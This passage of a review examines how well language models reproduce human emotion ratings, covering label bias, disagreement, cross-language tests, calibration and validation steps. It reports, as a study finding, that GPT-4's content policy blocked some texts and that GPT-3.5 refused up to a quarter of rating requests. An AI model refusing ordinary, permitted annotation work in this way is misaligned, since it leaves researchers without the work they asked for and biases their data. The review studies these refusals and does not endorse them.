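| Amusement | +10 | +15 | +9 | +2 |
| Neutral | −12 | −4 | −14 | +16 |

The three models that chose "disapproval" more often than people did also chose "neutral" less often. Qwen3-8B chose "neutral" more often than people did, and its EmoBank ratings similarly stayed close to the middle of the scale.

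Some of the excess arises because the models gave more than one label per comment on average. Inoshita and colleagues scaled the human choices for each comment to add up to 1, so the differences summed over all 28 labels show how many labels a model gave per answer. This comes to about 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.1 for Qwen3-8B. But the extra labels are concentrated in disapproval and related labels, while gratitude and love, for example, hardly increase, so the models do lean towards the negative.

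It is unclear how much this affects valence ratings. A model that labels a neutral comment as disapproval would presumably also rate its valence too low. Users can correct a constant shift with a small human-rated sample. Inoshita and colleagues did not check whether the models that overused disapproval also gave lower valence ratings on EmoBank.

The models matched people far better on gratitude than on realization, and likewise better on love than on approval. The table gives the rank correlations between people and models over the 2,000 comments.

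| Label | Lowest of the four models | Highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | .63 | .76 |
| Love | .51 | .66 |
| Approval | .10 | .15 |
| Realization | .06 | .18 |

To test whether explicit words explain this, Inoshita and colleagues gave each label a score for how clearly the text signals it. Half of the score is the similarity in meaning between the label and the comments people gave it to. The other half is the share of those comments with at least one word that a published word list links to the emotion. The five emotions with the highest scores (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) averaged a correlation of .47 between models and people, and the five with the lowest averaged .19. The word list alone did not reliably predict this correlation, so most of the score's predictive power comes from the similarity measure.

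People may also agree less with each other about approval and realization, which could explain the gradient. Each comment has only three to five annotators, and if their choices are close to random, no model can predict them well. To show that the models miss something that people see, Inoshita and colleagues would have to compare the correlation for each emotion with how well one group of annotators predicts another.

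*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tests models on emotional reactions that differ between cultures. It also reports that models working from text choose conspicuous emotions too often and more complex ones too rarely.

### A model's uncertainty barely follows human disagreement

A mean rating is only part of what a group of raters provides. Where people disagree, a researcher may want to know how much, and a substitute for human raters should then be uncertain about the same texts that divide people. Inoshita and colleagues tested this with the GoEmotions comments. They measured the spread of labels for each comment by its entropy,

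H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of choices that went to one label, and the sum covers all labels anyone chose. If every annotator chooses joy, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between joy and surprise, it is 1, and if they split evenly between three labels, it is about 1.58. They calculated the same figure from each model's 40 answers per comment and then correlated the two across comments.

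They also measured how much the two sets of label shares differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the model chose each label as often as people did and 1 if the model and people had no label in common. RoBERTa, the last model in the table, had been fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

| Model | Distance from human choices | Correlation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | .558 | .228 |
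| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .587 | .204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .584 | .219 |
| Qwen3-8B | .453 | .235 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | .299 | .471 |

The four prompted models were only slightly more uncertain about comments that divided people. The fine-tuned model followed human disagreement about twice as well, but it may have trained on some of the 2,000 comments, which could explain part of its lead. Its score of .471 is also better than it looks, because the entropy of three to five human choices is a rough estimate that no model could match closely.

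The prompted models did poorly even on easy comments, where all annotators had chosen the same emotion. The models' distance from the human choices on these comments was between .31 and .56, against .10 for the fine-tuned model. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that training on human labels from the same source matters more than model size, but both open models they tested have only 8 billion parameters, so they could not compare sizes properly.

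These results may not conflict with the finding that models disagree with one another most on the texts that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among 13 models on a yes-or-no question, while Inoshita and colleagues measured how much one model varied over 40 answers with 28 labels to choose from. Models may read an ambiguous text differently from one another even if each gives the same reading every time. Nakamura and colleagues found that variation in a single model's repeated answers can also help identify ambiguous texts, but less reliably.

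For ratings on a scale, the evidence is more about how much the ratings vary than about where the variation occurs. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* also reports that ratings of the same word or photograph varied less across a model's 20 runs than across people, for every model, dataset and scale in the study. GPT-4o's average ratings were still very close to the human averages, so a high correlation with human averages does not show whether a model reproduces the range of human opinion.

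### Why repeated answers from one model are not a panel

Twenty people who rate the same sentence differ in their history, mood and understanding of the scale. A model given the same prompt 20 times draws every rating from the same probabilities, so the variation in its ratings reflects how it spreads probability across the digits, not how people differ.

The headline about Italy beating France would please Italian fans and upset French ones, but a model asked for a typical reader's feeling might give a rating of 3 a probability of .95. About 38 of 40 answers would then be threes, and a researcher who treated them as coming from 40 people would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone feels strongly about the match.

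Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but Inoshita and colleagues warn that drawing repeated answers does not simulate human disagreement. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, all four models came closer to the human label shares, because random variation spread their answers over more labels. GPT-5.4-mini's uncertainty still followed human disagreement no better (the correlation was .216 at a temperature of 0 and .209 at 1). For Qwen3-8B the correlation rose from .114 to .210 but stayed weak.

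Training a model to follow instructions may also reduce the variety in its ratings. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared replies on Reddit and reports that models before this training capture the diversity of human speakers better than finished assistants do. The study measured the variety of written replies, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings.

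Some researchers describe a person in the prompt, giving details such as age and background, so that one model can answer as different people would. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that such prompts work better when people largely agree than when their opinions diverge. That limits their use for ratings, because researchers most need a panel of different raters when opinions diverge.

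Using several different models is a better idea, but they are less independent than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

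n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of .391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding models can't raise it above 1/φ, which is about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Applied to human annotators on three such datasets, the same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

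Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked how well a panel of models reproduces the whole distribution of human answers, which is closer to the question here. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third. The expected squared distance between this distribution and the answer of one person picked at random is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. For the combined answers of m people picked at random, it is 0.54/m. A panel of models with a distance of 0.18 is therefore worth three people, because 0.54/3 = 0.18. By this measure, 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people on three datasets of the kind Kohli used. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise this to 4.0 at most.

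Both studies concern logical relations between sentences, and emotion ratings may behave differently. The one comparison on emotional texts looks more favourable. In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026), three people and three models (GPT, Gemini and Llama) rated lines of songs. The average standard deviation was .251 for valence and .182 for arousal among the models, and .233 and .215 among the people, so the models disagreed about as much as the people did. But the averages don't show whether the models and the people disagreed about the same lines. If they didn't, the models' disagreement wouldn't help find the lines that people disagree about.

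Agreement among models is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three people and three models checked the emotion of 1,350 passages. The models' majority answer matched the people's majority answer on 58.1% of the passages, and on only 65.8% of those where all three models agreed.

### People disagree in different ways

A model might exactly reproduce the share of people who chose each emotion without reproducing how each person answered. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) gives an example with three annotators. In one case, the first chooses both fear and anticipation, the second chooses fear, and the third sees no emotion. In another, two choose fear and the third chooses anticipation. Two thirds of the annotators chose fear and one third chose anticipation in both cases, but in the first, one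 annotator saw both emotions, while in the second, each saw only one and they disagreed about which.

Öhman and colleagues looked for patterns of disagreement in records that keep each annotator's choices separate. In one, three research assistants labelled 1,677 short passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The two who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42% of the passages and shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one of them chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Much of this disagreement would disappear on a valence scale, where anger and disgust are both unpleasant. Disagreement between fear and anticipation would often remain, because anticipation can be pleasant.

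Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how people do the task. The third research assistant labelled only 184 passages and left the rest blank. When Öhman and colleagues counted the blanks as answers, this assistant's agreement with the other two was about .08. On the 184 passages alone, it was about .39. The researchers caution against treating .39 as a corrected version of .08, because the other two also agreed with each other more than usual on those passages.

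GoEmotions compared 76 annotators with others who had labelled the same comments. Most gave about as many labels as their colleagues, but one gave nearly two more per comment. There is no reason for a model to imitate habits like this, so some of the variation among human raters that prompted models miss isn't worth reproducing.

When people rate emotions on a scale, they can disagree about whether an emotion is present or about how strong it is. Öhman and colleagues studied both kinds of disagreement in *BRIGHTER*, a collection of texts in which 5 to 30 people rated each of six emotions from 0 to 3. Disagreement about presence varied widely between emotions and was about twice as high for fear as for anger. Among annotators who saw the emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six.

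These patterns suggest what to look at when a model's rating is far from the human average, though, as Öhman and colleagues stress, they don't show why any particular pair of people disagreed. If the individual human ratings are close together, the model has probably misjudged the text, unless the whole group misread it. If they fall into two groups and the model's rating is close to one of them, several people rated the text much as the model did. If one outlying rating has pulled the average away from the rest, the human average is the first thing to check.

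## How far the results carry over to other texts, languages and model versions

EmoBank consists of English sentences, and its ratings come from people who did not know the writers. A researcher may instead want to rate Polish posts, company reports or diary entries, and may use a model that nobody has tested on EmoBank. Several studies have measured how much these differences matter.

### Other languages

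Plisiecki, Flakus and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emotion Intensity in Polish Political Texts*, had 20 psychology students rate 10,000 social media posts on five-point scales, with five students rating each post. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then rated a test set of about 1,000 of these posts, with two rated examples in the prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned a Polish RoBERTa model on most of the other posts. The table gives the correlations with the students' average ratings. Its last row is the square root of the reliability of those averages, which is the limit described earlier.

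| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | .79 | .53 |
| GPT-4, two examples | .78 | .55 |
| Fine-tuned Polish RoBERTa | .87 | .75 |
| Highest possible r | .94 | .82 |

For valence, both GPT models did about as well as GPT-4 did on EmoBank, although emotional posts were overrepresented in the test set, which raises correlations. For arousal, the GPT models were far below the limit but RoBERTa was close to it, so arousal can be predicted from these posts much better than the GPT models did. The paper's final comparison gives higher figures for GPT-4, .88 and .66, but these are its correlations for happiness and sadness, apparently copied by mistake.

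*DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in five languages. Five native speakers rated each item from 1 to 9 for the feeling towards a named target in the text, such as nuclear energy, which differs somewhat from rating a whole sentence. The measure is the root mean square error for both scales combined: the square root of the average of the squared valence error plus the squared arousal error. GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 16 rated examples in the prompt. The second column estimates the error of a program that gives every text the average rating. This estimate is not from the paper, but is calculated from the published averages and spreads of the full datasets.

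| Texts | Same answer every time | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, environment | 2.41 | 1.82 | 1.77 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| German, party statements | 2.27 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Nigerian Pidgin, elections | 2.64 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| Swahili, politics | 2.88 | 2.32 | 2.26 | 2.24 | 1.86 |
| Chinese, environment | 1.13 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.68 |

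The prompted models did worst on Chinese when their errors are compared with those of a constant answer, which gives every text the same rating. GPT-5 mini and Gemini made larger errors than the constant answer, and Kimi K2's were only slightly smaller. Becker and colleagues describe Chinese as the language with the best results, which they explain by its ratings lying close to neutral. Swahili has the largest errors in the table, but its tweets also vary most in emotion. Kimi K2's error was 22% below the constant answer's for Swahili and 26% below it for German.

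The Swahili raters also disagreed a lot. An individual rater's valence ratings typically differed from the average by 2.96 points, compared with 1.06 in German. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the Nigerian Pidgin raters disagreed about arousal almost as much as the Swahili raters, and the models did well in Pidgin. Becker and colleagues suggest that Pidgin's similarity to English helped.

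These comparisons vary the kind of text as well as the language, and party statements differ from angry tweets in any language. *DimABSA* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the effect of language. The researchers machine-translated Russian restaurant reviews into Ukrainian and Tatar, and native speakers corrected 35.6% of the Ukrainian items and 45.5% of the Tatar ones. Rater agreement figures are identical for all three versions, so the translations apparently kept the ratings of the Russian originals. With one rated example in the prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking had an error of 1.78 for both Russian and Ukrainian and 1.94 for Tatar. GPT-5 mini had an error of 2.04 for both Russian and Ukrainian and 2.23 for Tatar. Both models' errors were therefore about 9% higher for Tatar, and awkward translations may account for part of that.

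Equal errors in two languages wouldn't make the ratings comparable. Lee and colleagues point out that people in one culture may keep their answers near the centre of the scale while people in another spread them out. People in different cultures may also use different amounts of emotional language for the same feeling. If Chinese posts average half a point closer to neutral than English ones, the writers may feel less strongly or the raters may use the scale differently.

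Arousal may also carry over between languages less well than valence in a model's internal activity. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) looked for directions in that activity that track each dimension. A valence direction carried over between languages in the multilingual model mT0, though not in the Qwen models. The arousal directions for different languages had almost nothing in common. The same method predicted people's arousal ratings of photographs with a correlation of .80, so it can find arousal in other material.

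### Writers' own reports

EmoBank's ratings for the writer's perspective are readers' guesses about what the writer felt. A study of how people feel needs the writers' own ratings, and a model that agrees with readers' guesses may agree less with them.

The service workers in the SemEval-2026 competition rated their own feelings. According to *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025), they wrote up to three times a day for two weeks at a time, between 2021 and early 2024. The competition's training data has 2,764 entries from 137 people, each answering "How are you feeling?" Some people gave the same ratings every time, so a model has no changes to predict for them.

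Hryhoryeva and colleagues won this part of the competition with GPT-5. Its ratings correlated with the writers' own at .667 for valence and .554 for arousal, compared with .557 and .299 for a simple program trained on BERT's representation of the texts. These figures reflect both differences between people and changes in each person over time. The arousal correlation is higher than that of any prompted model on EmoBank, but it depended on earlier ratings by the same people. Hryhoryeva and colleagues attribute it largely to writers whose previous entries were available as examples. On the development texts, GPT-5's arousal correlation was only .359.

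In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a language model estimated people's feelings from their daily accounts. The estimates agreed well with self-reports for valence and moderately for dominance, but the correlation for arousal was only .236. When the researchers reduced each scale to "lower" and "higher", Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was .539 for valence and .154 for arousal. Moving the boundary between lower and higher never raised kappa for arousal above .21.

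These results don't show whether a person would guess the writers' feelings any better. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human readers on the same texts. The ratings were of appraisals, or judgements about an event, such as how pleasant or sudden it was and who was responsible. Online workers had described events from their own lives and rated each on 21 appraisals from 1 to 5. For 1,200 of the descriptions, five other people then guessed the writer's ratings. Both the readers and GPT-4 saw the descriptions with the words that named the emotion blanked out.

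GPT-4's ratings were closer to the writers' own than a single reader's were. Averaged over the 21 appraisals, the root mean square error was 1.45 points for GPT-4 and 1.57 for the reader. For pleasantness, which is close to valence, the errors were 1.11 and 1.23, both large on a five-point scale. When Ruder and colleagues used the most common of five answers, the average error fell to 0.99 for readers and 1.12 for GPT-4.

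With voting, GPT-4's error for pleasantness fell from 1.15 to 0.59 points. This improvement is surprisingly large, because two of its answers to the same text typically differed by only 0.38 points in an earlier check, and answers that similar should gain little from a vote. The comparison of one GPT-4 answer with one reader is therefore more trustworthy, and it shows only that one GPT-4 answer is about as accurate as a stranger's guess.

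Strangers and language models don't identify an author's emotions very well from a post. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared authors' own emotion labels for their posts with labels from six readers and five language models. F1 scores ranged from .2 to .6 for the models and from .1 to .5 for the readers. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) cites evidence that readers from the author's own social group do better. It distinguishes the emotion an author feels from the one the author expresses and the one a reader perceives. A model that sees only the text has no direct access to what the author felt.

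### Short, specialist and sarcastic texts

Short texts are harder for both GPT-4 and people. Ruder and colleagues sorted the event descriptions into ten groups by length and found that errors fell as the descriptions got longer, then levelled off at around 400 to 500 characters. About 800 of the 1,200 descriptions had fewer than 100 characters, so the groups of longer texts were small and the exact length at which errors level off is uncertain. GPT-4 also gave more empty or inconsistent answers to short descriptions.

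More text doesn't help equally with valence and arousal. On the service workers' essays alone, without the lists of feeling words, GPT-5's correlation was .685 for valence, slightly above its overall .667, but .500 for arousal, below its overall .554.

Models can badly misjudge the rating scale on unfamiliar material such as company reports. With no examples, Kimi K2 Thinking had an error of 2.97 on Chinese annual reports in *DimABSA*, compared with 2.26 on Chinese restaurant reviews and 2.04 on laptop reviews. A single rated example lowered the error on the reports to 1.97. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best fine-tuned system in the competition on these data reached 0.48. Financial reports are formal, and their human ratings rarely reach the ends of the arousal scale, so a model that spreads its ratings widely makes large errors. The problem also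 occurs outside finance. In Japanese, Kimi K2 Thinking's errors without examples were almost the same for financial reports and hotel reviews (2.34 and 2.33), and GPT-5 mini did worse on the hotel reviews.

Models can also misjudge dominance in political texts. For a Russian passage about Tajikistan's 1992 election, human raters in *REGARD* gave an average dominance of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two models averaged 0.10. The researchers think that the models responded to the description of a crisis, while people noticed the power involved. The paper includes this passage, like the one about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, because the disagreement was large.

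A model can have a good average score and still fail completely on a rare kind of text, such as sarcasm. Suppose 2% of the sentences in a collection are sarcastic praise, which people rate 2 for valence and a model rates 4. These mistakes add only 0.04 points to the mean absolute error, so they are easy to miss unless the sarcastic sentences are scored separately. Clinical texts need their own test too. Ruder and colleagues assume that the people who wrote their texts were mostly healthy, and advise keeping this in mind when designing systems for patients.

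### Texts that a model refuses to rate

When Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 label emotions, its content policy blocked 3.7% of the event descriptions in ISEAR, 4.5% of the tweets and 2.6% of the Reddit comments. They left these texts out of their analysis. The policy targets harmful or sensitive content, so the missing texts probably include more violence, abuse and sex, and more strong and unpleasant emotion, than the rest.

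A few missing texts barely change an average, but they can distort the share of texts in a category. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are strongly unpleasant, with an average valence of 1.5, and the other 900 average 3. If the model refuses to rate 45 of the unpleasant ones, the average valence rises by only about 0.06 points, but the share of strongly unpleasant tweets falls from 10% to less than 6%. Refusals could also distort a comparison between two groups of writers if one group describes more violence.

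Refusal rates also depend on the model and the prompt. Plisiecki and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 with different numbers of examples on a separate set of about 1,000 posts, each rated for valence and arousal. They counted an answer as rejected if the model refused or replied that it couldn't judge the text. There were 3 rejections with no examples, 27 with two, and 483 with five, which is about a quarter of the ratings. The correlations for two examples (.77) and five examples (.74) are therefore not strictly comparable. GPT-4 rejected none of the test posts.

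### Ratings the model may have seen

A model whose training text included the published EmoBank or ANEW ratings could reproduce some of them without being able to rate new texts equally well. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, which used the ANEW words, reports no test for this.

One way to test whether a model has memorised the published ratings is to have new people rate the same sentences under the same instructions. The new averages would contain different chance variation. A model that judges the sentences should correlate equally well with the old and new averages, but one that has memorised the old ratings should agree better with the old averages, because it has also memorised their chance variation. Five new ratings on three scales for EmoBank's 1,000 test sentences would come to 15,000 ratings, or about $75 at the price Buechel and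 Hahn paid.

An easier test is to give the model the beginning of a row from the published file and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the exact ratings for many sentences, the file was in its training data. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because a model can be influenced by text that it can't reproduce.

The third option is to use texts with ratings that didn't exist when the developers trained the model. Plisiecki and colleagues did this, though they weren't testing for memorisation. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and published their study of newly rated posts in July 2024, so the model's correlation of .78 for valence can't come from memorised ratings. GPT-4's results on Tak and Gratch's short stories also suggest that its agreement with human ratings doesn't depend on memorisation. GPT-4.1's correlation of .79 on EmoBank is below the estimated limit, so it gives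 no sign that the model memorised chance variation in the ratings.

Models can therefore agree well with human valence ratings without having seen those ratings in training. This evidence is weaker for single words, whose ratings are short, widely copied and easy to memorise. New datasets also become less useful for testing this over time. The ratings from the 2026 competition are now public, so models trained later may have seen them.

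### Changes between model versions

A new version of a model can agree with people as well as the old one did and still distribute its ratings differently. On the Polish posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had nearly the same correlations with human ratings. But GPT-3.5 rarely gave a 4 for valence, and it gave many more 5s for arousal than the distribution of its other ratings would suggest. GPT-4's arousal ratings were distributed much like the students', while its valence ratings had two peaks. A researcher who switched models halfway through a collection of posts could mistake the resulting change in ratings for a change in public mood.

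A prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor. Becker and colleagues tried three wordings of the same instruction on their English texts. The table gives the errors.

| Model | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.76 | 3.12 | 2.65 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.81 | 2.41 | 2.07 |

GPT-5 mini was the best of the three models with the first prompt wording and Kimi K2 the worst, but Kimi K2 was clearly the best with the third. The second wording gave the worst results for GPT-5 mini and Gemini, but better results than the first for Kimi K2. Rewording the prompt changed Kimi K2's error by 0.74 points, more than the difference between its English and Swahili results with 16 examples (0.60).

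Hryhoryeva and colleagues compared their prompts using the open model GPT-OSS 120B, then used GPT-5 for their final entry. They assumed that whatever worked better on the first model would also work better on the second. In one check, GPT-5 was somewhat better at valence and about the same at arousal, but that doesn't show whether the prompts ranked in the same order on both models.

Even a fixed model version can rate the same text differently from run to run. Ruder and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on 108 texts at a temperature of 0.7. Ratings from two runs typically differed by 0.61 points, averaged over the 21 appraisals. The rank correlation between runs was .97 for pleasantness but only .67 for how much attention the event demanded.

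Companies withdraw old models, even those with a specific version name such as "gpt-4-0613". Anyone who wants to repeat a study that used GPT-4o should first check whether OpenAI still offers the exact version. With an open model such as Llama or GPT-OSS, researchers can keep a copy of the files and run the same model years later. For a model that only its developer can run, the best substitute is to publish every rating with the prompt, settings, date and full version name. Others can then reanalyse the ratings after the model is withdrawn, though they can't produce new ones.

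## How to check and correct model ratings before using them

Published correlations come from other texts, prompts and model versions, so researchers need to test a model on their own texts before using its ratings. A few hundred human-rated texts are usually enough to estimate how well the model agrees with people, adjust its scale, and correct the average of thousands of its ratings.

### The steps of a validation study

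1. Write down what the ratings are for and how large an error would matter. If two groups of texts are likely to differ by 0.2 points, an error of 0.3 points in one group would ruin the comparison.
2. Draw a random sample from the collection, including its short, dull and offensive texts.
3. Have several people rate each sampled text. Give them the same scale definitions and perspective as the model, and don't show them its ratings.
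4. Split the rated texts at random into two parts. Try out models, prompts and examples on one part, then run the final version once on the other.
5. For this second part, report r, the mean absolute error and CCC with intervals. Add the average and spread of both sets of ratings, the reliability of the human averages and the number of texts the model failed to rate.
6. Repeat the test when the model version, the prompt or the kind of text changes. The human ratings can be reused if the texts are still of the same kind.

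At the price Buechel and Hahn paid for EmoBank, having five people rate 200 texts for valence and arousal would cost about $10. Trained raters cost far more. If the only goal is to estimate an average over a large collection, one rating each for 1,000 texts is better than five each for 200, because rater errors average out over many texts. Measuring r takes several ratings per text, because r is lower when the human averages are unreliable.

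Splitting the texts keeps the researcher from mistaking a lucky prompt for a good one. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true correlation of .75 with human ratings. If their chance errors on 100 texts were independent, the best prompt would typically score about .82. In practice the prompts are tested on the same texts, so the best score is inflated by less than this, but it still tends to be too high.

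### How precise a small test is

A correlation from a small sample is a rough estimate. The usual way to calculate its interval converts r into a quantity z whose chance variation is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of texts. The formula r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) converts each end of the interval back to a correlation. For an r of .75 on 100 texts, z is 0.973 and the margin is 0.199, so the true r could plausibly be anywhere from .65 to .82. The table also gives intervals for an r of .45, a typical value for arousal.

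| Texts | Interval for r = .75 | Interval for r = .45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | .60 to .85 | .20 to .65 |
| 100 | .65 to .82 | .28 to .59 |
| 200 | .68 to .80 | .33 to .55 |
| 500 | .71 to .79 | .38 to .52 |

With 100 texts, the interval for arousal includes both GPT-5.4-mini's .34 on EmoBank and GPT-4o's .51. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many texts.

The easiest way to get a confidence interval for CCC or the mean absolute error is the bootstrap. A program draws texts at random from the sample, putting each one back, until it has a new sample of the same size. It recalculates the measure, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, the program should calculate the difference between their scores in every new sample. Both models rated the same texts, so the interval for the difference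 is usually narrower than their separate intervals suggest.

### An example from psychotherapy

Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, studied how therapists' behaviour relates to what clients say next. They had about 2,000 hours of transcripts, too many for people to rate. To check the models' ratings, six trained students rated the strength of nine emotions in 450 client utterances on a scale from 1 to 5. The study did not include valence or arousal.

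They first chose GPT-4o-mini, partly for its low cost, but its agreement with the students was below .50 for fear, anxiety and depression. They then ran five other models with the same prompts and switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash for the emotions. Its average agreement was .743, compared with .606 for GPT-4o-mini. The table gives Gemini's results on six of the emotions, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement is measured by the intraclass correlation, which is also lower when the model's ratings differ from the students' in average or spread.

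| Emotion | Agreement among people | Agreement of model with people | r, model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | .84 (.80–.87) | .80 (.73–.85) | .67 |
| Anger | .80 (.73–.85) | .80 (.75–.84) | .68 |
| Contempt | .66 (.55–.73) | .77 (.72–.81) | .71 |
| Fear | .67 (.56–.75) | .71 (.63–.77) | .58 |
| Surprise | .70 (.61–.77) | .68 (.58–.75) | .53 |
| Depression | .71 (.62–.77) | .66 (.59–.72) | .60 |

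The two agreement columns measure different things, so the model's higher figure for contempt doesn't show that it agrees with people better than they agree with one another. The human figure is the reliability of the average of six raters, while the model's is apparently the reliability of the average of its rating and the human one. For anger, the model's ratings correlate with the human ones at .68, which by the Spearman-Brown formula gives an average with a reliability of .81, close to the reported .80. The r column is therefore the better guide to how well the model's ratings match the human ones. The reliability of the human average limits r for anger to about .89, so .68 leaves room for improvement.

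Chen and colleagues averaged three ratings per utterance, published their prompts and recorded the exact model versions. But they used the same utterances to choose the best of six models and to report its agreement, so the reported agreement is probably slightly too high. They also balanced their samples across labels instead of drawing them purely at random, which can change a correlation.

The associations were small. When a therapist's empathy score was one standard deviation higher, each client measure differed by at most 0.12 standard deviations. Correlated errors in the empathy and emotion scores could produce associations of this size. A sample of 450 utterances is too small to rule this out, because the margin of error for a correlation near .1 is about .09.

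### Calibration

Calibration converts a model's ratings with a formula fitted on texts that people have also rated. The simplest formula is a straight line:

adjusted rating = m_y + b · (x − m_x)

A linear correction replaces each model rating x with m_y + b(x − m_x), where m_x and m_y are the average model and human ratings in the sample. If b is s_y/s_x, the human standard deviation divided by the model's, the adjusted ratings have the same average and spread as the human ones, and the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) equals r, the correlation between the model and human ratings. Ordinary regression instead sets b to r·s_y/s_x, which gives the smallest squared error but narrows the spread of the adjusted ratings, so CCC is only 2r²/(1 + r²).

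Niu and colleagues' GPT-4 valence ratings of EmoBank sentences show how much this can help. The table is calculated from the published correlation (.764) and standard deviations (1.16 for GPT-4 and 0.54 for people), assuming that both sets of ratings average 3.

| | A rating of 5 becomes | CCC | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.0 | .58 | 0.82 |
| Same spread as people | 3.9 | .76 | 0.37 |
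| Regression | 3.7 | .74 | 0.35 |

The adjustment more than halves the error but leaves r at .764. Results on new sentences would be slightly worse, because the averages and spreads in a sample are estimates.

A straight line fits badly if the model exaggerates only at one end of the scale. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, can correct this kind of exaggeration. Suppose texts a model rates 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average human ratings of 2.4, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.5. The human ratings for 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the adjusted ratings are 2.4, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.5. The method can give neighbouring ratings the same value, but it can't reverse their order. Because the curve is flexible, it needs more human-rated texts than a line does.

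Calibration can't fix a poor ordering, so no rising line can bring the CCC of Qwen3-8B's arousal ratings above their correlation of .19.

Inoshita and colleagues tested three kinds of calibration on emotion labels for 2,000 Reddit comments. They fitted each method on four fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest, changing the split until they had tested every comment. Temperature scaling spreads or concentrates a model's choices over the labels. Bias correction subtracts how much more often the model uses a label than people do. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve for each label. The table gives the distance between the models' label choices and people's, where 0 means a perfect match.

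| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .558 | .587 | .584 | .453 |
| Temperature scaling | .546 | .562 | .572 | .449 |
| Bias correction | .505 | .559 | .518 | .487 |
| Isotonic regression | .491 | .518 | .500 | .471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the distance from the human choices by 12.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, 11.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4% for Llama. It brought 62% to 64% of the comments closer, so more than a third didn't improve. It made the match worse for Qwen3-8B, where the best method gained less than 1%. That model had no strong bias towards particular negative labels, so there was less to correct. The calibrated models remained far from the fine-tuned RoBERTa model's .299.

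These results concern the distribution of labels, but Inoshita and colleagues did not calibrate their EmoBank ratings. Simple corrections could help more there, because some models' ratings had a wide spread and wrong averages. They also advise against using a model without human checks for any label on which its rank correlation with people is below .3. By that rule, GPT-5.4-mini could label only 12 of the 28 categories unchecked.

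### Correcting a conclusion drawn from many ratings

With thousands of ratings, a small consistent error in the model can look like a real difference between groups. Suppose two groups of 5,000 posts each are equally pleasant, but the model rates one group 0.05 points too low. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.018, so the difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (p < 0.01).

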